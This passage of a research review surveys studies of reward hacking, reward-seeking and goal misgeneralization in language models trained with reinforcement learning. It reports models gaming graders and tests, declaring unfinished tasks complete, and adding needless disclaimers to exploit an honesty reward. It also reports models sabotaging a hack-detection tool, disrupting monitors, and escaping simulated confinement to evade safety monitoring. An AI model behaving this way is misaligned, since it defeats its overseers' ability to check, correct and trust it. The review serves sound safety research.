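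Friedl and colleagues prove a version of this objection. Their paper is about getting an AI system to report its beliefs honestly about facts that its developers can't check. In one example, a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a model learns to predict correctness. The developers want the model to say what it believes about the code, but it could instead learn to give the answer the engineer would give, which would make it an *evaluation simulator*. The two policies differ on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

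One theorem covers an evaluator who makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict. Reproducing those mistakes earns more reward than being honest, so every agent that is optimal for the training reward under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. The other theorem covers an evaluator who is always right in training but would be wrong somewhere outside it. If the training method does not favor one optimal agent over another, it may still produce an evaluation simulator, so perfect feedback in training can't guarantee an honest agent.

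These results apply only to training that depends solely on behavior, a narrower scope than the paper's title might suggest. They show what may happen but don't estimate how likely it is. A pretrained language model already knows a lot about what people mean by "fix the bug", and training may favor that concept over a theory of the grader. Friedl and colleagues do not rule out methods that use more than behavior, such as feedback based on a model's internal workings.

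Variety may also actively favor the general rule. Suppose a tenth of a training mix is exploitable, but through a hundred different flaws, such as a published fix left in the repository's history or a grader that accepts any program with the right exit code. Each specific trick then works in only 0.1% of the training, while the habit of working out what the grader checks works in the full 10%. The *Beam* formula implies that splitting the same exploitable share among more flaws weakens the push toward each trick, but not toward the habit that works on all of them.

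*Physics of RL*, a blog post, turns this idea into a toy model with two kinds of rollout. In one kind, the language model reasons about how to obtain reward, and in the other it simply does the task. Each kind has its own success rate in each environment. That rate improves with practice, and practice in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. Training makes the kind that earns more reward more common.

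In this model, more environments can let reward-seeking become dominant even if it starts out very rare. On logarithmic axes, the number of environments needed rises almost linearly as the initial probability falls. The result depends on conditions that may not hold. In the simulations with varied environments, reasoning about reward had to raise the average success rate from the start and transfer between environments at least as well as ordinary skills. The model also treats the two kinds of skill as separate, so learning to program better doesn't improve rollouts that reason about the grader. According to the post, this assumption is unrealistic, but relaxing it would probably make reward-seeking easier to reach.

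Readers of the post raised further doubts. One suggested that context-specific drives might make the best strategies in that context easier to notice and learn. Another wanted the model to account for the effort of reasoning about reward, which has little benefit if it is only added on top of the skill that performs the task. The post reports no experiments on language models, but it proposes creating models with a known tendency to reason about reward and then training them on one environment or many. Its prediction is worth testing but is not yet evidence that variety has this effect.

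The premise is at least realistic. Schoen, who works on scheming at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, writes that in enough environments models both reason about a literal "grader" and search for it. But reward-seeking is only one possible proxy goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* groups it with other simple motivations that would lead a model to do as well as possible in training, and argues that it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

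### What could separate the model from its grader?

The most direct response is to make graders accurate. If no exploit works, then $f = 0$ and the gain $f(1-s)$ disappears. Reasoning about the grader also becomes less useful when the best way to satisfy it is to do the task, and this weakens the main condition in the toy model. The ambiguity remains, as the second theorem of Friedl and colleagues shows, but training no longer rewards the model for resolving it in the wrong direction.

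Varied graders can eliminate narrower proxies. Suppose tests grade half of the calendar tasks and a reviewer who reads the patch grades the rest. A model that only aims to pass tests will lose reward in the second half, but a model that works out which grader it faces and satisfies that one will not. Varied graders would also discourage this second strategy if the model could not tell which grader applied, because its best guess might then be to do what the instructions ask. *Physics of RL* concedes a related point in a footnote, where it assumes that the model can infer the reward function well enough to make reward-seeking worthwhile.

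Developers can also add tasks where exploiting is possible but costs reward. As an illustration, suppose an audit catches a fraction $d$ of successful exploits at random and replaces their reward of 1 with $-c$. Exploiting then earns $(1-d) - dc$ on average, which is less than honest work earns when

$$d > \frac{1-s}{1+c}$$

If the audit only cancels the reward, so that $c = 0$, it must catch more than 40% of exploits when honest work succeeds 60% of the time, and more than 90% when honest work succeeds 10% of the time. A penalty of $c = 1$ halves both figures. Detection therefore needs to be best on hard tasks, where the exploit already had its largest advantage.

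Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, give a practical example of adding situations that count against a proxy. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to investigate other models for bad behavior. Under their first two reward schemes, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. A reward for doing better than another investigation of the same target was harder to exploit, but they still had to include targets with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms low. These targets distinguish "find what is there" from "report a problem", much as a moved coin does in CoinRun. In the best configuration, they made up half of each batch, far more than the few percent that sufficed in CoinRun.

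Penalties don't remove the reward from exploits that escape the audit. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that penalizing detected hacks can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor can't detect. If this happens, $d$ in the formula above falls during training, and an audit that was strict enough at the start may become too lenient. They instead confine what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this could also prevent hacks that the monitors missed.

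Redwood Research's essay mentions *inoculation prompting*, which leaves the graders unchanged. The developer tells the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable for this task. A model motivated to follow instructions can then exploit the grader and get nearly as much reward as a reward-seeking model, so training creates less pressure to replace the first motivation with the second.

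### Measuring the pressure on a trait

Most of these arguments are about which traits training makes more common, and developers can measure that. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which Apollo Research published in December 2026 with coauthors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper tests the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. Its goal is to use measurements to settle disputes that have so far rested mostly on qualitative arguments.

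*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how a measurement of this kind can work, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be the trait score of a completion, for example 1 if it exploits the grader and 0 if it does not. Let $\omega$ be the completion's weight, meaning how much more or less likely it is at the next checkpoint than at the current one. The change in the average trait level $T$ is

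$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The covariance, called the *selection* term, is positive when training makes completions with the trait more likely. The second part, the *transmission* term, measures how the score of the same completion changes between checkpoints. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the prompt and the completion's text, because these stay the same.

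Suppose 10% of completions exploit the grader and an update makes each of them 1.5 times as likely. Their share rises to 15%, so the covariance is 0.05. The researchers estimate the covariance from a sample of completions and compare the change it predicts with the change they observe directly. They also apply the method to traits in a model's internal activations, training only the layers above the one where they measure the trait to keep the transmission term at zero. One experiment changes how well a proxy matches the right answer by varying the accuracy of the hints given to a model, and tracks the influence of wrong hints.

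For a diverse mix, a developer could calculate the selection term separately for each environment to see where exploiting, or reasoning about the grader, is increasing. The environment where it increases may not be the cause, because an update from one flawed environment can change behavior in all the others. To find the cause, the developer would have to apply updates from one environment at a time and measure that behavior in the rest. Repeating this experiment with one environment and with many could test the toy model's prediction that variety favors reward-seeking.

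A covariance also doesn't show that the trait caused the reward, since a trait can spread because it tends to occur in the same completions as something useful. And the measurement covers only traits that someone has thought to score. A model that pursues the intended goal and one that silently pursues the grader's approval can produce the same text in every training task, so any score based on that text will be the same for both.

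## What happens to reward hacking in language models trained on many environments?

Searches of recent preprints found no controlled test of whether training in more environments makes a language model hack less. Such a test would vary the number of environments, keep the share of flawed ones fixed, and count hacks in held-out environments. The closest studies show that hacking learned in flawed environments can spread to unfamiliar tasks, sometimes along with worse behavior. They also show that using many different flawed environments does not prevent this. But none compares a broad mix of environments with an equally flawed narrow one, so they are better evidence about flawed rewards than about variety.

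### The missing comparison

Zeng and colleagues' puzzle collections would suit such a test. A researcher could plant an exploitable flaw in the graders of a quarter of the environments in the collections of 4, 16 and 256 (1, 4 and 64 graders), train a model on each collection, and measure how often each model cheats in held-out environments that also have flaws.

The number of different exploits would matter too. The model can memorize a single trick that all 64 flawed graders accept, but if each grader accepts a different trick, the model may instead learn to look for whatever the grader fails to check. Varying the exploits separately from the environments would show which kind of variety changed the model's behavior.

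Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, came closest to testing variety and hacking together, but they varied the supervised examples that came before reinforcement learning, not the environments. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on about 13,600 recorded attempts, mainly from two sources, and another on about 78,000 attempts from a wider range of sources. Both copies then trained in the same terminal environments, which the team had not yet filtered for flaws. In some runs, the reward gave partial credit:

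$$r = 0.5 \times (\text{share of tests passed}) + 0.5 \times (\text{1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0})$$

With partial credit, a model that passes eight of ten tests and stops there earns a reward of 0.4. When training followed the narrow examples, the model's reward and its score on similar tasks rose, but its scores on outside benchmarks fell and its outputs became shorter. The researchers read its attempts and concluded that it had mostly learned to satisfy some of the tests and then declare the task finished. When training followed the broad examples, scores on outside benchmarks rose with both partial credit and an all-or-nothing reward.

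Yao and colleagues suggest that a model with more skills can solve more tasks honestly and so has less need for shortcuts. This fits the earlier calculation, where the gain from exploiting, $f(1-s)$, shrinks as the honest success rate $s$ rises. But the broad set of examples was also almost six times as large as the narrow one. The team had made a sample of the broad set the same size as the narrow one, but used it in a different experiment. They also inferred hacking from benchmark scores and from reading the model's attempts, without measuring a hack rate, so part of the fall on outside benchmarks could be ordinary overfitting.

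The same paper varied the number of domains used in reinforcement learning. The model solved 32.3% of held-out tasks before reinforcement learning, 49.2% after training in two domains, 53.6% after four and 53.9% after eight. These results show that skills learned in a few domains can carry over to others. However, the team had already filtered the environments for flaws, and the comparison counts only solved tasks, so it doesn't show how adding domains affects reward hacking.

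### Can one environment teach a model to cheat elsewhere?

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured hacking exactly by building an environment with two rewards. The task is an arithmetic game. For example, the model might have to combine 3, 5 and 20 into an expression equal to 35, such as $3 \times 5 + 20$. The model receives the problem and the test in separate files and can change both. The training reward depends on whether the test passes. A second reward, not used in training, depends on whether the expression solves the original problem. An attempt counts as a hack if it earns the first reward but not the second.

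When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only two learned to hack. The other six got better at the game, although they could also have cheated. The researchers then tried a common first step, supervised training on a stronger model's answers. They collected answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks that o4-mini had produced without being asked to.

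After training on these answers, the models still almost never hacked. But once reinforcement learning began, several that had not hacked before learned to do so. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96% of attempts in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero after the same preparation, so the outcome also depends heavily on the starting model.

The researchers also varied the share of hacks in the supervised data, keeping the total at 2,000 examples. With hacks in 5% of the examples, Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate during reinforcement learning leveled off at about 19%. With 10% or 20%, it reached roughly 45% to 52%. Testing the effect of breadth would instead require varying the number of environments while keeping the share of hacks fixed.

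Cheating then spread to a different kind of task. The team tested the trained models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and showed the models some of the tests. Another language model judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests involved cheating, such as writing the expected answers into the code. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of cheating solutions rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after supervised training and 17% after reinforcement learning.

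This measure could also rise if the models lost honest programming ability, because failed attempts don't count. But if the number of cheating solutions had stayed the same, honest passes would have had to fall about 17-fold to raise the measure from 4% to 41%. It's more likely that the models cheated more often. They also cheated in a new way, by copying expected answers, whereas the arithmetic game had mostly taught them to override the test.

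Training in a single narrow environment was therefore enough to increase cheating elsewhere. This fits the view that narrow training is risky, but it doesn't show that a broad mix of environments with the same flaw would be safer. The models might have generalized cheating just as well, or better, from many such environments.

### Do models learn individual exploits or a general habit?

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tests transfer between exploits more directly. The research group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed verifier. It fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds, then tested them on the other 13.

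Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b each found about 35% of the exploits in the test when the prompt asked for them. Without that request, gpt-oss-20b still exploited the verifier in about 25% of cases, while Qwen3-32B did so in fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to find unfamiliar exploits, so the difference was in how readily they used them.

This experiment used supervised training on examples of hacking. EleutherAI had first tried reinforcement learning with smaller Qwen models, which learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The experiment also had no models trained on only one or two kinds of exploit, so it shows that knowledge of 13 exploits can carry over to others, but not whether training on 13 leads to more transfer than training on two.

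Another team used reinforcement learning alone to train two larger models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on a varied set of hackable coding environments. Many earlier studies had used a few exploits that worked every time, but here the models needed a wider range of exploits, some of which required attention to the particular problem. Both models learned to hack, and they also hacked more in held-out environments with a different structure.

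The transfer was uneven. In some new environments, the models often tried the first exploit they thought of and gave up if it failed, even though a short search would have found another. The researchers concluded that training had mostly taught the models a set of exploits and a mild tendency to use them, rather than a general drive to obtain reward. But nearly all the training tasks involved software, and the researchers acknowledged that longer or better-tuned training might have produced something more general.

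### Does hacking lead to other misbehavior?

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that learning to hack can change much more than how a model writes code. They gave a pretrained model information about certain exploits, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents that resembled ordinary training text, and then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production runs.

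The model learned to hack, as expected. It also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to those coding tasks. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool 12% of the time. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to broad misbehavior *emergent misalignment*.

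*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. The models trained on programming problems that could be passed with any of three known exploits. When the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, the models still learned to hack in most runs. When training on synthetic documents replaced this prompt, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither gpt-oss model did.

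The resulting misalignment was much less consistent than the hacking. The table shows how often some of the most misaligned models misbehaved. The average includes tests not shown here.

| Model | Source of knowledge about exploits | Average | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% | 2.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% | 1.3% |
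| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% | 1.2% |
| Olmo 7B | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% | 2.1% |

One test often accounts for most of a model's average misalignment. The Olmo 7B model with the 65% result gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of general questions. A second run of the same training produced 39% on the test about framing a colleague. Training on documents raised the average misalignment of two models before reinforcement learning began, so reward hacking did not cause all of it.

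The experiment that used reinforcement learning alone found even less misalignment. Its two models became frequent hackers, but their scores stayed near zero on the six misalignment tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. The researchers also told the model during training that hacking was completely unacceptable, hoping that repeated disobedience would make it misbehave more broadly. The model learned to ignore the instruction, and its results on the held-out misalignment tests barely changed.

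These studies suggest two opposite ways that the variety of exploits could affect misalignment. Golechha and colleagues suspect that their models memorized the three exploits. They expect that a much larger variety would push a model toward general reward-seeking and make it more misaligned. Alternatively, a few repeated exploits might teach a model to see itself as a cheater, while many different ones might teach it separate skills that have little effect on its character.

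The near-zero scores after training on varied exploits fit the second idea better. But that experiment used different models from those MacDiarmid and colleagues trained, and it left out the synthetic documents, which may have taught the earlier models to associate hacking with malice. Anthropic's production environments may also have been more varied than either set of open ones. None of these studies changed only the number of exploits.

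### What happened in Anthropic's own environments?

A larger experiment at Anthropic shows that training on a varied set of flawed environments can produce a dangerous model. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model, one of its larger types, on 80 real reinforcement learning environments that models had hacked in earlier training runs or that reviewers had found to be hackable.

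The resulting model strongly pursued high scores and would take harmful actions to succeed at a task. The company tested it in simulations where another language model produced the results of every action, so no real system was at risk. Some simulations drew on real security incidents from the summer of 2026. The model tended to break out of its simulated confinement and attack other simulated systems. In other tests, it would tamper with its own reward, give dangerous advice to satisfy a grader and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring.

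Anthropic ran the same security simulations on an earlier version of the model, from before this training, and on several of its public models. None misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is the most informative because it isolates the effect of the additional training. The company's summary gives no rates, so the size of the effect is unclear.

The experiment shows that variety is not enough to prevent hacking when every environment is flawed. It is weaker evidence about an ordinary mix, in which most environments are sound. In the earlier illustration with an honest success rate of 60%, exploiting gains 0.4 if every environment is flawed but only 0.04 if a tenth are. A tenth is closer to Anthropic's own situation, since it flagged just over 10% of its production environments in an April review. The experiment also did not compare the model with one trained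 just as long on one or two of the 80 environments, so it cannot show whether the variety made the model better or worse.

A habit can spread within a broad mix of environments, as happened during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in their prompts, but the model also wrote these notes in tasks that didn't. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, losing three days of training, and changed the environments before continuing.

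The habit spread to tasks without a reviewer, even though the model was also trained on those tasks. A note to an imaginary reviewer may not lower the reward in a task graded by tests, in which case training on such tasks would not discourage the habit. The same could be true of an exploit that earns reward in a few environments and doesn't reduce it in the rest. However, Anthropic stopped the run early, so nobody knows whether more training in the other environments would have removed the habit.

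### Does reward-seeking grow during training?

A model can come to care more about its grader without hacking more often, because honest work also earns reward under a sound grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a way to distinguish caring about the grader from hacking it. They change what a model believes about its grader and test whether its behavior changes accordingly.

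1. They write thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a world in which the grader prefers one option and another authority prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might favor single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership favors double ones.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
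3. They give both copies the same tasks, without mentioning any preference, and compare what they do.

The documents describe what each authority wants and never show a model acting on it, so the model can't just imitate an example. Putting the two authorities in conflict matters because a model that wants to help users might otherwise assume that they like whatever the grader likes. Let $p$ be the rate at which a model shows some feature when it believes that the grader wants it and the other authority does not, and let $q$ be the rate when it believes the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

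$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive value means that the grader influences the model more than the other authority does, and a value near zero means that the two have about equal influence. The logarithms keep the measure sensitive to changes when a feature is already very common or very rare.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in nearly every test. The main exception was the version trained to please the user, which slightly favored the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. This may be because the original model already favored the grader.

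They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader over users, leadership or a fictional European law grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later checkpoints weren't simply better at absorbing documents. The rise in preference for the grader was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain in the other two.

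The effect also extended to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On the logarithmic measure, the difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint's honesty depended more on what it believed the grader rewarded. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it was more honest than the early checkpoint, so an ordinary honesty test with an obvious grader could have made it look better. A second task, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

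Reward hacking and reward-seeking also appeared together in two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack. On a set of short programming tasks, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The synthetic documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so training on hacks seems to have made them more responsive to graders in general. This casts some doubt on the view that such training teaches only specific exploits. However, a model that responds strongly to what it believes about a grader may still make little effort to find out what an unfamiliar grader rewards.

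*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how an environment might grade or oversee them as capabilities training went on. The increase appeared across alignment tests, capability tests and games. The rate of successful hacking stayed very low during the same part of training. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a model that, in a small artificial setting, also came to favor hints about reward over direct instructions.

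These results weaken the argument that training on more varied tasks is enough to remove reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues also doubt it, since reward-seeking can earn reward under every grader. A developer who counted only successful hacks could conclude that training was going well while the model focused more and more on its grader. However, their data come from a single training run, which they did not compare with a narrower one. The data therefore show that reward-seeking can grow during this kind of training, but they don't establish whether the wide range of environments caused the growth.

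### What happens when the training prompt permits hacking?

In inoculation prompting, the prompt permits hacking during training to change what the model learns from a flawed reward. In experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, this reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still hacked in more than 99% of attempts. This is strong evidence that how the model understands hacking, which is no longer disobedience when the instructions allow it, affects how far misalignment spreads to other behavior.

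The open replication did not clearly reproduce this benefit. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six versions of the prompt, ranging from a request not to hack to a request to hack. The model learned to hack with all of them, and it had the highest rates of misalignment on two tests when trained with the inoculation prompts. But the replication used only one small model, and the training penalized it for moving away from the original model. The team later found signs that this penalty reduces misalignment, which would make any benefit harder to see.

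Khalifa and colleagues tested whether inoculation prevents hacking itself. They told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to exploit the loophole during training and removed the instruction afterward. This nearly eliminated hacking in the test, but the model's honest performance dropped early in training and only partly recovered. Forbidding changes to the tests also reduced hacking, but the stricter wording of this ban drove honest performance to zero.

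Two other remedies worked better in that environment. Removing the few hacks from the supervised examples kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly, the best result of any method. Reducing the reward for detected hacks also preserved honest performance, and larger reductions lowered the cheating rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Both remedies require recognizing hacks, which is easy when every hack involves changing a file but much harder in most office tasks.

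### Does more varied safety training help?

The best evidence for variety comes from safety training. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their hacking model ordinary safety training from human feedback, using only chat-like prompts. The model then behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Training on more varied prompts was effective against the remaining misalignment. The chat prompts had left out the situations where the bad behavior persisted, much as the original CoinRun levels always had the coin at the end.

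A later experiment found a similar limit. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used synthetic documents, supervised examples and reinforcement learning to teach gpt-oss-20b a short constitution, a written set of rules for its character. During the reinforcement learning, a judge checked whether answers followed the rules. One rule was never to game an evaluation. They then trained the model in hackable coding environments, which rewarded it for breaking that rule.

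ImpossibleBench measures hacking with coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating or by treating the test as a special case. On one part of the benchmark, the hack rate of the original gpt-oss-20b rose from 3% to 38% after training in the hackable environments. The versions with character training also learned to hack.

The researchers then tried to protect the character by continuing to reward it. They mixed questions about the constitution into the coding run, and the answers made up about a quarter of the text the model produced in each step. The extra training did not reduce hacking on the coding tasks, even though some of the questions rewarded the rule against gaming a metric, which the flawed environments taught the model to break.

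The character training had some lasting effect, which was strongest on tasks unlike those that rewarded hacking. After the same reinforcement learning, the character-trained models hacked about half as often as gpt-oss-20b on short written tasks with obvious loopholes, which looked nothing like the coding environments.

In another experiment from the same paper, the researchers rewarded the models for answering harmful requests that came in a particular format. Halfway through training, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests and gpt-oss-20b to 82%, but by the end the rates were about the same. The character-trained models first reasoned that their rules did not apply in 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% without character training. They apparently still remembered the rules and had learned to argue around them.

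By contrast, Anthropic reports from its own research that alignment training environments can substantially reduce both reward hacking and reward-seeking. The form of the training may explain part of the difference. Khursheed and colleagues asked single questions about the constitution, while the hacking took place over many turns of coding work. They suggest that rewarding models for following the rules in similar multi-turn tasks might work better. All of their coding environments were also hackable, so the pressure to cheat was much stronger than in a mix of mostly sound environments.

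## Do the lessons of game levels carry over to language models?

The experiments with randomized game levels support three lessons, but none transfers unchanged to language models. Agents need to train on many levels to become competent at new ones. Training makes agents rely less on a misleading feature only if it varies that feature. And a small share of levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy can change which one the agent pursues. Language models can fail in the same way as the CoinRun agent. When researchers rebuilt the coin experiment with math questions, several models learned the proxy.

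### How the two settings differ

A CoinRun agent starts with random parameters, and Trinh and colleagues found signs that it never learned to represent the coin. A language model already has concepts such as a bug, a test and a correct answer, so training can strengthen a concept instead of building it from scratch. In an extreme example from *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Qwen3-8B improved substantially on benchmarks after training with incorrect rewards, while comparable Llama and OLMo models did not. The paper traces such gains in Qwen models to memorized answers that training made easier to retrieve, although its evidence is weaker for Qwen3-8B than for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

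A language model also knows about cheating, which can help it look for exploits. A game agent has no concept of cheating, though it can still find an exploit by chance. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%, and in 72% of the hacking episodes the model's reasoning included an explicit rationale. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, seven leading agents hacked in 57.1% of runs and often submitted exploits they had recognized as invalid.

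Prior knowledge can also attract a model to useless objects. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent in a grid world picked up a key in 17% of attempts although there was no door to unlock. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time, while an indifferent agent would have done so about 50% of the time. This agent was already attracted to keys when it entered the grid world, unlike the agent in the keys-and-chests game, which learned to value them from its reward.

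A simple model shows why the starting point matters. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a language model as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy $i$ has weight $w_i$. They prove that training drives out every policy that earns less than the highest reward $r^*$. If policies $i$ and $j$ tie for the highest reward, the one that was more common at the start pulls further ahead:

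$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)(r^* - \bar r)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward of the whole mixture. When the coin is always at the end of the level, getting the coin and reaching the end tie in this way. Fixing the bug and satisfying an accurate grader also tie. By this formula, training on such tasks would strengthen whichever tendency was already stronger in the model, until it mastered the tasks and $\bar r$ reached $r^*$. Real training also changes the policies themselves, so the formula is only a guide.

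In both maze agents and language models, the effects of earlier training persisted after later training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 96 maze agents to reach one kind of object and then another. After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first object, even features that the second object lacked. Khursheed and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in language models. They trained two versions of a character-trained model in the same hackable coding environments. The version that had learned its rules as assignments then hacked 52% of the time on one part of ImpossibleBench, compared with 13% for the version that had learned the values behind the rules.

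A developer can also tell a language model its goal in words, whereas the CoinRun agent had to infer its goal from reward. Instructions should make a model less likely to learn a proxy, but their effect is limited. In *BAITBENCH*, prompts that drew attention to whether a result was valid reduced hacking by only 6.2 percentage points. In an example that Højmark and colleagues selected for its clarity, a late checkpoint of o3 was asked for an odd number but saw a note about a grader that rewarded even ones, and it ignored the request in order to satisfy the grader. Across their tests of reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints chose the action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of attempts.

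Instructions also tend to be incomplete. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn studied game agents that could be told some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, and subtle features of the environment seemed to determine which goal they pursued.

Cost makes the game approach harder to copy for language model agents. A program can generate millions of CoinRun levels for almost nothing, but 10,000 agent tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million at the $200 to $2,000 per task that Epoch AI's interviewees reported. Liu and colleagues add that simulating proprietary systems may not be feasible at any price. These costs make it more valuable to find the few tasks that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. If 2% of the 10,000 tasks were enough, those 200 would cost $40,000 to $400,000, provided the developer knew which proxy to test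 for.

The last difference is in where the misleading cue comes from. In CoinRun, the cue was a position on the screen, and the researchers could separate it from the reward by moving the coin. For a language model, the cue may be the grader. Every environment has a grader, so varying the environments may remove misleading cues less effectively for language models than it did in games.

### The coin experiment with math questions

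Clean examples of language models pursuing wrong goals were hard to produce at first. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* describes testing whether a model that had learned to summarize news would invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but this looked more like odd behavior than competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) came much closer to the CoinRun design in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned grade-school math problems into questions with four options and used GRPO to train ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. One version of the 1,266 training questions always had the correct answer as option A, and the other had the same answers in random positions. The test used 135 new questions with shuffled answers. Every reward in training was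 correct, as in CoinRun, but when A was always right, a model earned the same reward for choosing A as for solving the problem.

Many of the models learned to choose A. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it for 33% of the test questions after training on shuffled answers and for 99% after training with A always correct. Its accuracy was 67% after the shuffled training and 26%, about the level of guessing, after the other. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, even though nothing in training had discouraged simply choosing A. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model had more parameters than some of the models that kept solving the problems.

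Some models still worked out the right answer before choosing the wrong option. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but then selected A. A language model judge found this kind of mismatch in 66% of that model's test answers, and a stricter check that compared only the final numbers found it in 19%. Similarly, the game agent still avoided monsters skillfully but went past the coin.

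The habit also spread to other subjects, such as biology and logic. After training on questions whose correct answer was always A, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A for 72% to 80% of 50 questions on these subjects, compared with 24% to 32% after training on shuffled answers. Asked to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work, it chose killing in 84% of samples when that was option A and never when it was option B, so it had learned to prefer a position rather than harm.

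The training procedure probably made the proxy easier to learn, because the models often had to choose an answer before they could work out the problem. In the first of three stages, they gave only a letter, and in the second they gave the answer before their reasoning. Training for reasoning models usually puts the reasoning first and might produce a weaker effect.

### Adding irrelevant text to what agents see

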